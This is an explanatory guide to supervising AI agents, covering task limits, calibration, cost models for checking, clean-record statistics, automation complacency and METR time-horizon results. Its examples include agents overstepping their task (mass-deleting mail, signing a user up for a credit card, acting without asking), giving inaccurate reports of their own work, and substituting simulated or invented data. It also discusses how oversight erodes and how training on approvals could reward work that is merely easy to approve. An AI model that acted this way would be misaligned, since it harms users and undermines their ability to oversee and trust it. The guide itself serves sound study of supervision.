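# What users need to know about an AI agent's task limits, and how to monitor it in a new setting

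## AI agents, their task limits and what calibration means

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, with effects outside the conversation. It may send an email, move a file, fill in a web form or rewrite a program. People who give an agent a task have to judge whether to trust it with the task, and later whether to accept the result. Both judgements become harder when the agent moves to an account, website or body of data where it has little or no track record.

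The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives both OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, defines an agent as a large language model that keeps a persistent state, plans several steps towards a user's goal, calls on outside tools, and acts without needing approval for each step. A chatbot is not an agent by that definition because it lacks the tools and persistent state, and neither is ordinary automation, such as a mail filter, because it lacks the language model. The line is less clear in products such as ChatGPT, which can both answer questions and host agents. The practical difference, according to *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), is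 that a conversational model supplies information and leaves the work to the user, while an agent does the work.

### One mailbox, from instruction to result

Suppose a user with 400 unread messages types, "Sort my inbox. File the newsletters, archive the receipts and flag anything that needs an answer this week." A chatbot with no access to the mailbox can reply only with text, such as a list of folders or directions for writing filter rules, so the user still has to move the messages.

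With an agent, the user first connects the mail account, which gives the agent tools for listing, reading, labelling and moving messages, and possibly for deleting and sending them. The language model receives the instruction and a description of these tools, and first requests the list of unread mail. The surrounding software runs the request and returns the list to the model, which uses it to produce the next step. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another action. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes tools as both sensors and effectors, because an agent can use them to learn about the mailbox, as when it opens a message, and to change it, as when it moves one.

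While working, the agent has to decide what the instruction left open. An order confirmation with a discount code at the bottom could be a receipt or an advertisement. An invitation for Sunday may or may not need an answer "this week". Mittal and colleagues consider this discretion unavoidable because people delegate in short, high-level instructions that do not say how to do the job.

While the agent works, the user may see a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots. Before a riskier action, such as permanently deleting messages, the agent's software may show a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve that one action. Supervision consists of monitoring and checking. Monitoring is following the agent's actions while it works, with the power to stop it, and checking is examining the finished work before accepting it.

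Monitoring an agent while it works is different from checking what it did. Bansal and colleagues list what a user needs to know at each stage: what the agent is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it reached the goal, and whether it changed anything else on the way. In their example of a side effect, an agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. A user who checked only the booking would miss the credit card. Users also can't rely on the agent's closing message instead of checking. In one of the Reddit accounts that Mittal and colleagues collected, an agent reported updating 15 files, but in one of them it had defined a function that was never called.

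### What agents do in late 2026, and for how many people

Agents can now do more than one-off tasks. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, announced agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities". *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026), a review of the launch, describes these "dots" as persistent agents inside ChatGPT that keep their context and continue working over time. Such an agent could sort a mailbox every morning without a new instruction that would prompt the user to review how it does the job.

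Users are also giving agents larger tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed usage data from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. Between the start and middle of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This figure covers submitted tasks, whether or not Codex completed them successfully. More than 10% of users ran three or more Codex agents at once at some point each week, which leaves them less attention for each agent.

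OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in early June. About a fifth were knowledge workers, who used it mainly to produce documents such as reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's announcement, puts the combined total for Codex and ChatGPT Work at more than 35 million by the end of September. The two totals cover different products, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. ChatGPT as a whole had over 1.2 billion weekly users at that point, about 34 times as many as the two work tools. All these figures come from OpenAI and don't include use of its competitors' agents.

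### Three kinds of task limit

A task limit defines which tasks a user can safely give an agent. It depends on the agent's ability, consistency and authority, and the agent can fall short on any one of these while doing well on the others.

The simplest kind of limit is a task the agent cannot do. If the receipts in the mailbox are scanned attachments and the agent has no tool that opens them, it cannot read the amounts. Such limits are hard to learn because they often hold only under certain conditions. When Bansal and colleagues asked a 2024 version of ChatGPT to plot features from a public dataset of leaves, it plotted simulated data. ChatGPT could browse the web in other circumstances, but the tool it used to run code had no internet connection. A user who knew only that "ChatGPT can browse" would have expected real data. Users also cannot rely on asking the agent what it can do, because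 its answer may be wrong. One user in Mittal and colleagues' Reddit collection reported that an agent denied being able to send email although it had a Gmail connector.

Inconsistency is harder to see because the agent has already done the task at least once. A language model's output varies from run to run, and the mailbox or website changes as the agent acts on it, so the same instruction can lead to different steps. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that proves the same theorem twice but verifies its proof with a theorem prover in only one of the two runs. The user still cannot say whether the agent proves theorems reliably. In the mailbox, an agent might flag a landlord's letter on Monday and file a nearly identical one under newsletters on Thursday.

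An agent can perform an action skillfully without having the authority to take it. For example, an agent asked only to sort a mailbox may flawlessly delete 3,000 old messages to tidy it. Mittal and colleagues focused their collection on this kind of conduct and left out cases where an agent simply could not solve a problem. Of the 6,623 failures they identified in Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, 7.5% were actions outside the scope of the task and another 4.2% were consequential or hard-to-reverse actions that the agent took without asking. Because these are shares of complaints, they do not give the chance that an agent will overstep on a given task.

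These problems need different remedies. A better tool may fix an inability, while inconsistency calls for repeated trials or for checking every result. Overstepping calls for narrower permissions, since greater skill alone does not make an agent safer in this respect.

### What makes a setting new

An agent's setting is the accounts, data, tools, websites and people it works with. A setting is new when the agent has little or no track record there, even if the instruction is identical.

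In a law office, the mailbox instruction applies to different data, since some of what looks like a newsletter is a court circular with a deadline in it. The scale may also change. If the agent misfiles one message in 100, a mailbox of 400 messages contains four errors, which the user may well come across, but an archive of 40,000 contains 400, and nobody will read the whole archive to find them. The stakes are higher too, because a missed deadline harms a client more than a missed invitation harms the user at home.

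Tools and permissions are less visible. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, defines an agent's action space as the set of actions it can take in the world. An agent's tools determine that set. ChatGPT, for example, can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with login details, or a code tool with access tokens. All three give access to the same files, but a logged-in browser may give access to much more. How much the agent does without direction depends instead on how someone has configured the system, so switching off permission prompts creates a new setting even if the tools stay the same.

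The agent can also change while its setting stays the same. Bansal and colleagues note that updates alter what an agent can do, so users may need to relearn its limits.

### Calibration in numbers

Calibration is how closely a user's estimate of an agent's performance, made before or after the work, matches its actual performance. The simplest measure is the estimated success rate minus the actual success rate. If an agent succeeds at 70 of 100 tasks, a user who expected 90 successes was overconfident by 20 percentage points, and one who expected 50 was underconfident by 20. A user who reviews the 100 results afterward and believes 85 are right is overconfident by 15 points.

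An agent's actual success rate is hard to know. At the usual 95% confidence level, 70 successes in 100 comparable tasks are consistent with a true rate of about 60% to 78%, and 7 successes in 10 with a true rate of about 40% to 89%. A user who has watched an agent sort ten batches of mail has therefore learned rather little about how well it will sort the next hundred.

An overall figure can also hide a great deal. The following invented user expects 70 successes in 100 on every kind of mailbox task.

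| Task type (100 of each) | Expected successes | Actual successes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing newsletters | 70 | 95 | −25 |
| Archiving receipts | 70 | 85 | −15 |
| Flagging urgent messages | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| Drafting replies | 70 | 40 | +30 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The user is exactly right on average but wrong about every task type, by an average of 20 points ignoring signs. As a result, the user will waste time checking newsletters and will send bad replies. The agreement in the bottom row also depends on the mix of work. If drafting grows to 60% of the tasks, with 20% for flagging and 10% each for newsletters and receipts, the actual rate falls to 54%. The user is then overconfident by 16 points, although neither the agent nor the user's expectations have changed.

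*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, provides terms for describing these faults. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. The user in the table has no resolution, because they have the same expectation for everything from 40 to 95. Functional specificity means that trust applies to particular functions of a system and not just to the whole system. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as capability changes over time, including when the context changes. A user needs temporal specificity when an agent enters a new setting.

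### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is an act, which trust guides but does not determine, because other factors also affect what a person does. A person may trust an automated system but not use it because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system they don't trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system, regardless of how much they trust it. For example, a user with a meeting in ten minutes may accept the agent's sorting of the mailbox despite having serious doubts about it.

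For this reason, a questionnaire about trust cannot show whether people rely on a system when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance against whether the AI's advice was correct. The most basic scheme it describes compares whether the AI was right with whether the person accepted its advice, and it applies to agents as follows.

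| | User accepts | User rejects or redoes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Agent is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance is accepting an agent's action or result when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or redoing its work when it is right. Lee and See describe cases of both from before AI agents, calling them misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

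The idea of accepting or rejecting AI advice only partly fits agents. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, but an agent may act before the user decides. Accepting then includes approving a permission prompt, letting a step run, or leaving finished work as it is, and a user can do the last two without noticing. Rejecting helps only while the user can still stop or undo the action. Ibrahim and colleagues also define overreliance more broadly, to include delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. By that definition, giving an agent the power to delete mail could count as overreliance even if every deletion turned out well.

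Good calibration alone does not stop a user from accepting wrong results or rejecting right ones. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right. A user who knows this but cannot tell right results from wrong ones might accept 70 at random. On average, that user accepts 49 right results and 21 wrong ones, and rejects 21 right ones. A second user with the same expectations also accepts 70 results, but can recognise which results are wrong and so accepts only the right ones.

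## When to delegate, how much to check, and why past success may not carry over

To tell right results from wrong ones, a user needs information that the agent may not provide, and the agent needs information that only the user has. Bansal and colleagues divide this problem into twelve challenges. Five concern what the agent must convey to the user, three what the user must convey to the agent, and four apply in both directions. The table states each challenge as a question that someone delegating a mailbox to an agent should be able to answer.

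| Direction | Challenge | The user's question | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to user | Abilities | Can it read scanned receipts with the tools it has here? | Before |
| Agent to user | Next actions | Is it about to delete messages or only move them? | Before and during |
| Agent to user | Current activity | What is it working on now, and why? | During |
| Agent to user | Side effects | Did it also unsubscribe me from anything? | After |
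| Agent to user | Reaching the goal | Did it flag every message that needs an answer? | After |
| User to agent | Goal | Does it know what I count as urgent? | Before |
| User to agent | Preferences | Does it know to leave a doubtful message where it is? | Before |
| User to agent | Feedback | Will it treat the landlord's letters differently next time? | After |
| Both | Verification | How can I confirm its work without rereading everything? | Throughout |
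| Both | Consistency | Would it sort the same messages the same way tomorrow? | Throughout |
| Both | Level of detail | Does its summary leave out a step I would want to see? | Throughout |
| Both | Past interactions | Is it still following an instruction I gave last month? | Throughout |

The answers help a user decide what to check. An agent's abilities and consistency determine how often it will be right. Its next actions and their side effects determine how much harm a mistake could do. The trace and summary affect how long a check takes and how likely the user is to find the mistake.

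### When a check pays

A simple model combines these quantities. Let p be the chance that the agent gets a task right, L the loss from an error that the user doesn't notice, and r the effort of repairing an error that the user catches. Let d be the chance that a check catches an error, and c the effort of the check. L, r and c are in the same unit, such as minutes.

Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With a check, the user always pays c. If the agent has made an error, the user also pays r with probability d, or L with probability 1 − d. Comparing the two totals shows that checking pays when

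(1 − p) × d × (L − r) > c

Suppose an agent drafts replies to clients and gets 90 in 100 right. A wrong reply takes 120 minutes of calls and apologies to fix once it is sent, but only 5 minutes to correct as a draft. Checking a draft against the earlier emails takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Each check therefore takes 3 minutes but saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 115 = 9.2 minutes. Checking saves time overall unless the agent gets more than about 96.7% of replies right.

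Now suppose the agent sends each reply before the user reads it. The user loses 120 minutes to a wrong reply whether or not they spot the error, so r equals L and the left side of the formula is zero. The 3-minute check saves no time, however carefully the user reads. The user therefore has to check an irreversible action before the agent takes it, which is the purpose of a permission prompt. Checking afterward can still show the user how often the agent errs. If it also lets the user limit the damage, r is less than L and the action was partly reversible.

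The model assumes that each task has at most one error that matters, that repairs work, and that the user never "corrects" something that was already right. It also assumes that the user knows all five numbers and that severe errors are as easy to catch as trivial ones. L is an average, so it can hide a small chance of a disaster.

Another assumption is that the person who checks also bears the loss, which is often untrue at work. If an employee bears only 20 of the 120 minutes lost, the check takes 3 minutes and saves that employee 1.2 on average, so skipping it is rational for them. In the formal model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), workers who are poor at detecting errors may delegate too much and check too little from the employer's point of view, even if their beliefs about the AI are accurate. People do seem to respond to such incentives.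 In the experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), a larger bonus for doing the task properly reduced overreliance, and harder-to-understand explanations increased it.

### Delegating or doing the task by hand

The same numbers can show whether to delegate at all. Suppose writing a reply by hand takes 15 minutes and goes wrong 1 time in 100, and instructing the agent takes 1 minute. The table gives the expected total time per reply in minutes, including time lost to errors.

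| Loss from an unnoticed error | By hand | Agent, unchecked | Agent, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 120 | 16.2 | 13.0 | 6.8 |
| 1,200 | 27.0 | 121.0 | 28.4 |

When an error would waste little time, the user should delegate without checking. If an error would waste 120 minutes, checking is worthwhile. At 1,200 minutes, the user should write the reply themselves, because two in 100 of the agent's replies still contain errors after checking, compared with one in 100 of the user's own. Huang and colleagues show that the best choice can change abruptly, so two people with slightly different abilities to verify should work in quite different ways.

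Whether to delegate a task often depends on how long the result takes to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, contrasts extracting fields from documents with work that depends on judgement. A person can compare an extracted date with its source in seconds, so the tool is worth using even if someone reviews everything. Checking a judgement can take nearly as long as making it. People may also do worse with an unreliable tool than with none. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research that puts this risk below about 70–75% reliability for automated decision aids, although the threshold for an agent will depend on the task.

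Users must also decide how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which every extra minute has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. The user should stop when another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 minutes to repair, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. The user should stop once the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%, which takes about 12 minutes for an agent that is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 minutes for one that is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished results still contain an error. A better agent saves checking time, but the finished work becomes no more accurate until the agent's own error rate is below 0.85% and its work can be left unchecked.

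In this model, misjudging the agent's error rate wastes time, and underestimating it wastes more than overestimating it. If the agent errs on more than about 8.5% of tasks, a user who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does will save about 12 minutes per task at first, but lose 33.5 minutes overall after dealing with the missed errors. A user who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. These figures depend on how quickly a check finds errors. Lijo tried other patterns of finding errors, and overtrust did not produce more accurate work in any of 12 comparisons. Lijo also ran an experiment, but the reviewer was an AI model, so we still don't know whether people check in this way.

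### Where to check in a long task

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step task correctly only about 35% of the time, if one wrong step spoils the rest. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) works out where to place checks in such a task. In its model, a user who finds a problem at a checkpoint goes back to the last verified step, looks for the first error, corrects it and waits for the agent to redo the rest. Checking more often takes time but shortens the search and leaves less work to redo. An algorithm picks the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

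In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks and 265 with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. Of the participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks. These checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, but added 4.5% when it came late.

Every run in that comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues used in their model, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks on those runs would only take time, so the average saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller. The model also counts only time. For high-stakes actions, Zhou and colleagues suggest future work on mandatory checks that don't depend on the agent's estimated accuracy.

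### What a clean record proves

All these calculations need an error rate, which users usually have to infer from experience. Suppose an agent has sorted 30 batches of mail without a mistake. An agent with a 10% failure rate would still do this about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042. After n independent successes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate q solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives approximately 3/n. The upper bound is therefore about 10% after 30 successes and 1% after 300.

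In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who hear of operations with no complications. Users of agents can apply the rule to work out how much they must check before it is safe to stop. In the example of client replies, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below 3.3%. To be 95% confident that it has, the user would need to check 91 replies in a row and find them all correct. In Lijo's example, where the threshold is 0.85%, the number is 352.

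The 10% bound is a pessimistic limit, not a best estimate. A user who starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely should, after 30 clean runs, expect a rate of 1 in 32, or about 3%. At that rate, checking a reply takes 3 minutes and saves 2.9 on average, so it is not quite worth it. At the 10% bound, it saves 9.2 minutes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire in decision calculations and recommends using the full range of plausible rates. The bound is more useful for judging how bad the agent could be, which matters when a single error would be ruinous.

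How much a clean record shows also depends on how thoroughly the user checked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on medical harms, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no events. If a user's checks catch only 30% of errors, 30 apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 32%. If the user never checked, the record is almost no evidence of reliability. The runs must also be independent, and 30 issues of the same newsletter are closer to one test than to 30.

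### Why the record lapses in a new setting

The 3/n rule assumes that future tasks come from the same mix as past ones. In a new setting the mix may differ, so the bound no longer applies, however long the record. Engineers face the same problem when they reuse a component that has worked well elsewhere. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, require similar environments, an unchanged component, and a complete record of use and failures. They say even a bug fix usually makes it a different component. By that standard, an update to an agent's language model would also restart the count of past tasks.

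One of their examples is the Ariane 5 rocket. Its engineers reused a guidance subsystem from Ariane 4 and reduced testing because of its good record. The new rocket had greater horizontal acceleration, which the old software could not handle. Both the main and back-up computers crashed on the first flight in 1996.

A setting can also change gradually. On Schäbe and Braband's assumptions, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had delivered roughly 50,000 treatments before the first of at least six incidents in which it gave patients massive overdoses. One fault had been there from the start but appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators became that fast only with practice.

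A record from an old setting may still be useful evidence in a new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how useful for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. The calculation assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and some prior confidence that failures are rare. In the paper's example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. Even this limited reuse depends on a good reason to think the new setting is no worse, which a user who moves an agent from a personal mailbox to a law office does not have.

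The other quantities in the decision model can change too. Suppose that in a new office the agent gets 80 in 100 client replies right, and each wrong one loses the user 240 minutes. The user doesn't know the clients, so a check takes 6 minutes and catches only half the errors. Checking is still worthwhile, since it saves an average of 23.5 minutes for the 6 it takes. But delegating with a check now takes an average of 31.5 minutes per reply, including time lost to errors. Writing replies by hand would take 27.2 on the same basis, even if each took 20 minutes to write and three in 100 went wrong. The user is now better off writing the replies by hand, although delegating them was right in the old office.

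### Why monitoring weakens as automation improves

The model treats d, the chance of catching an error, as fixed, but in practice d may fall as automation gets better. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Operators then stop practising the skills they need to take over, and they lose track of the current state of the process. Manual operators would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called in during an emergency has no time to do that.

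Monitoring is hard in itself. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happened on the display. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators may also be unable to judge the decisions of a system that was installed because it decides better or faster than they do. Bainbridge calls it the "final irony" that the most successful systems may require the most operator training, because people so rarely need to step in.

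AI agents differ from power plants in that a user can often pause them or examine their finished work the next morning. But Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. If an agent can't open a receipt and enters a plausible amount instead, even a user who reads every line may miss the error.

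Later researchers call one form of this weakening complacency, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines as monitoring less often than one should, with worse performance as a result. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, reports that it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Users face such competition when they run several agents at once or do their own work while an agent runs. A related problem is loss of situation awareness, in which the person no longer perceives or understands what is going on.

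Watching an agent less can be reasonable. As the agent improves, each check finds fewer errors, so under the decision model, the user should check less often. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* discusses some theorists who make the same point about monitoring in general. But the user's attention may fall so far that more errors get through even though the agent makes fewer. If an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks and the user catches 80%, 20 get through. If it improves to 50 errors but the user now catches only half, 25 get through.

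Evidence is mixed on whether automation's reliability affects how well people monitor it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, however, people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* also reports that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is.

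### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents. They argue that the way companies now design and deploy agents erodes the abilities people need to supervise them. Their argument rests on five premises, some better supported by evidence than others.

They start from the premise that people must supervise agents during a task. Developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, some actions are irreversible, and a review of the output alone will miss some errors. The decision model supports supervision during the task for irreversible actions. For reversible ones, such as moving newsletters to a folder, a check afterward may be enough.

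The next premise is that supervising an agent is too demanding in the way agents now present the task. Users have to pursue a goal, approve actions, judge the agent's steps and foresee their consequences while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read. After repeated permission prompts, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Researchers can test this premise in controlled experiments by planting bad actions and counting how many users stop them. Product records show how often users approve actions.

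Mitchell and colleagues also argue that users under this load turn to unreliable shortcuts. They cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents. Some developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. Experiments on checking finished work also test this premise, especially when the errors are silent defects.

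The fourth premise, that prolonged use of AI weakens people's skills and critical thinking, is harder to test. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research on automation and other uses of AI, including an essay-writing study that found reduced brain connectivity among users of language models. These findings don't show that months of supervising agents make someone a worse supervisor, and a single experimental session can't either. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time and test them without the agent.

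The last premise is that training may create a feedback loop. Tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers treat the approvals as a sign of success. Training on that signal could produce agents whose work is easier to approve but no better. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. Confirming it would require evidence about both users and how developers use approvals in training.

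One can argue for redesigning agents without accepting all five premises. If users are overloaded and fall back on bad shortcuts, current designs support supervision poorly, whether or not users' skills decline. The stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" depends on that decline.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise, often several steps at a time. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it does not show that people won't adapt. They also argue that better traces and explanations won't solve the problem, because these help only if users read them critically, and no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. They reject the idea that better alignment will make supervision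 unnecessary, because nobody has yet shown that it can and because models trained on users' ratings inherit the users' lapses.

Their remedies include breaks, regular practice without AI, and asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the user catches them. This would measure d. Users otherwise have little way of knowing it, since they don't see the errors they miss. Bainbridge warned against raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors therefore need to be rare, and someone has to remove any the user misses before the work goes out.

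## What tests of agents show about the tasks they complete reliably

A user with a new agent has no past runs from which to estimate its error rate, so the first estimate has to come from elsewhere, such as published tests. Researchers give different agents the same tasks under the same conditions and score every run, which few users have time to do. The results from 2026 show that agents can complete some very demanding tasks, but they are less encouraging about how regularly agents do so and whether they keep to what the user asked for.

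### Task length as a measure of difficulty

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR introduced in 2025. It rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For the others, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

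The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the time, so one can write it as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h / 4^(1/b).

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's May 2026 risk report put the 50% horizon of the best public models from February and March at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours. The report judged that companies' unreleased models probably reached at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. The public models' 50% horizon is about eight times their 80% horizon, which implies that b is about 0.67. With that value, the formula gives the task length for any other success rate.

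| Chance of success | Human time for the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds |

Only the top two rows are METR's. The others extrapolate from its curve, probably too far. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve also fits short tasks badly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. The table still shows that a user who needs 95% reliability should think in much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests.

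The report's estimate of the 50% horizon is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar range because METR had few very long tasks, had often guessed how long they take humans, and was running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 12 hours into 5 or 28. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so horizons are better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what one agent can do.

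These results also go out of date quickly. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was about five hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

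### What a horizon leaves open about a particular task

An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user can't tell from a task's length which of these groups it belongs to.

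The test tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, so a job that takes an experienced employee two hours may count as a much longer task. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than only by automatic scoring.

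Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two of them led its general capability index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with horizons for research tasks inside two AI companies, using data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios show that a horizon can badly mislead someone who applies it to different work. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general capability index and the companies used other tasks.

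Even an accurate horizon would measure only one quantity in the decision model, the chance that the agent gets the task right. It doesn't measure the loss from an error or the effort of repairing it. For example, emptying a mail archive takes a person a few seconds, so it is among the shortest tasks an agent can do, but it may be impossible to undo.

### Doing a task once and doing it every time

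People often delegate a task to have it done repeatedly. If each run succeeds with chance p and the runs are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. An agent that sorts a mailbox correctly on 95% of days has about a 36% chance of getting through 20 working days without a mistake (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If it succeeds on 99% of days, it has about an 8% chance of getting through a year of 250 working days without a mistake. To have a 95% chance of getting through 20 days without a mistake, it would need about a 99.7% chance of success each day.

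The formula goes wrong when p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent always files newsletters correctly but gets receipts right on only 90% of days. Its average is 95%, so the formula again predicts a 36% chance of 20 error-free days for either job, but the actual chance is 100% for newsletters and 12% for receipts. A user who tracks the two jobs separately can see that only the receipts need checking.

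Real agents show this pattern. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put agents into simulated organisations for one workday at a time. Other AI models played their colleagues, with their own roles, authority and goals. The 100 tasks covered everyday work in 60 occupations, such as updating a schedule or answering a customer, and an agent passed only if it met every requirement for the day. Eleven models, most of them tested at two levels of reasoning effort, did each task three times.

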